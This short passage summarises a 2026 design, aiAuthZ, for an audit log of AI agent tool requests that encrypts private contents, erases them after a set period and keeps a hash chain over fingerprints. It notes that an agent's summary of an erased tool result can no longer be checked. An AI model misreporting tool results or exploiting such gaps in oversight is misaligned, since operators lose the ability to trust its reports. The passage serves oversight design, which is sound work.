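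*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an audit log that keeps private contents encrypted and erases them after a set period. The hash chain covers fingerprints of the contents, so it remains valid after the erasure. An auditor can still confirm that a tool request took place and see whether the system allowed it. But nobody can check the agent's summary of a tool result once the result is erased, so the operator has to compare the two before then.
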